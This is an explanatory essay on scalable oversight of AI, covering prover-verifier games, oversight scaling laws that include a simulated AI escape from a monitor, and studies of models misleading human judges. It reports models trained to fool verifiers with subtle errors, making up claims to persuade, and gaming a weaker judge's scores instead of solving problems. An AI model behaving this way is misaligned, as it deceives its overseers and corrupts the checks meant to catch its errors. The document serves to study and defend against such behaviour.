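According to the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator debate paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of a stable argument. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

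### A prover and a verifier

Cem Anil and colleagues connected prover-verifier games with the supervision of AI in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, later tried a version at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier accepts.
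3. The verifier trains again on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit got better at judging the helpful ones, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgments, but worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors had become subtler.

Training the prover to write clearly made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, the translated solutions 56.9%, and the ordinary method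 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also think the ordinary method might have done better if its prover had reasoned before writing.

Barreto divided the work on Problem 728 in a similar way, using one AI system to find an argument and another to translate it into Lean. Lean's kernel is a stronger verifier than a small model because it follows fixed rules and needs no training. But Lean has its own legibility tax, because a formal proof can be vastly longer than the original. The two cases differ most in how to check that a translation is faithful. Kim and Lee could compare two final answers, but for a theorem an expert has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

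### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They treated it as a game between an overseer and an opponent and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess:

**chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))**

If the opponent's rating in the game is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins one time in 11. A model's rating in a particular game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so the researchers measured both in four games: debate, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a search for faults planted in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its monitor.

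Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time have only a 49% chance overall. For a starting gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games. The chances fell as the gap grew. The estimates come from curves fitted to older models in simplified games, so the ranking of the games is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

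In some games, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Formal proof comes close to this, because no prover, however intelligent, can get a sound kernel to accept a false theorem. But Lean's kernel wasn't always sound in 2026, so it can still be the weak point.

### When the judge's approval becomes the target

Tao applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, to AI and mathematics. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. It would filter answers well if the model had never trained against it. But a model trained against the judge is also rewarded for the wrong answers it accepts, so the model learns to write more answers like them. The share of wrong answers that pass then rises, although the judge hasn't changed.

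*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model with a reward that imitates human approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. People checked the model's answers from before and after such training, with three minutes for each question about a long story and ten minutes for each program. The model barely improved at either task. But people accepted its wrong answers about the stories 65.1% of the time after one version of the training, up from 41.0%, and its wrong programs 18 percentage points more often.

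Much of this evidence now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the program scoring answers about stories was never given the stories. The model in training was given so little of them that it usually couldn't have worked out the right answer, so it could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

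They corrected only one of the original experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Their result suggests that what the judge and the model can see matters a great deal, because training gives a model less incentive to bluff when it can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it.

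*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small Qwen models were rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, the number of claims they made up per game rose from about one to more than six. This shows the danger of rewarding persuasion alone, but most training also rewards other things.

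A judge can become unreliable when a model is trained to earn high scores from it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell, because the model had learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems.

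The researchers then added a critic, using the same model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters for real tasks because nobody has an answer key to show when training should stop.

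The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every time by writing at length. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was not rewarded for doing so. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy improved, but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

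Bug bounties have the same weakness, since reporters earn money only if maintainers accept that the fault exists. But a person who sends curl a bad report is rejected and has to decide whether to try again, while a training run makes thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever worked.

### The case for relying on checkable work

These communities show that people can safely accept work they could never have produced. Anyone with a laptop can check the proof of BB(5) without understanding how people found it. A maintainer can confirm a crash that only an AI system had noticed. Neither check gets much harder when the system that produced the work gets smarter.

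The person also needs a short statement of what the work achieves, using definitions that experts have already examined. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had such a statement because it used the one in Mathlib.

Experts can also put work into a form that others can check. On the day OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, five mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof, which they had verified, and connected its main ideas to earlier research. They did for human readers roughly what Kim and Lee's translator does for a verifier. Other mathematicians could then rely on a proof written for people and on five named colleagues who vouched for it.

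### What a supervisor of AI may not have

A community can reject a claim or leave it unsettled. curl's team took a month off from vulnerability reports, and mathematicians still haven't accepted Mochizuki's 2012 proof. Someone supervising an AI agent may have to decide within minutes whether to approve its next action, and a training run needs a score for every answer. A supervisor could reject everything doubtful, as prover-estimator debate does, but would lose much of the useful work. Communities also cope with having too few checkers by waiting, so a shortage of checkers affects supervisors immediately if they can't wait.

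The best critics in these communities are independent and enjoy finding mistakes. The user who found the 1977 paper had no stake in Barreto's proof, and any other member of the forum could have found it. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic was another copy of the model it criticised. An AI company could hire outside critics or use a competitor's model, but it would have to arrange the independence that a forum already has. Tao describes acceptance by other mathematicians as slow, human and outside the control of authors and their tools. This makes acceptance harder to game, but also hard to reproduce inside a company that wants an answer the same day.

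The biggest difference is that most real tasks have no flag, kernel or reproducer. The debate and prover-verifier experiments used questions with known answers because researchers couldn't otherwise have scored the results. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when the question involves values or has no clear answer. Among the communities, only the Voynich researchers regularly face such questions.

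Many tasks fall in between. Kallel and El Louadi point to compliance rules and financial models, where a machine can check part of the work but people still have to judge most of it. They recommend that organisations name the people who will make those judgements and give them time to do it, because otherwise people will quietly skip the step. Splitting the task helps with the part a machine can check. If an AI system recommends that a hospital close a ward, for example, an administrator can confirm the costs and patient numbers, but must still judge whether to close it, which is what the administrator wanted help with.
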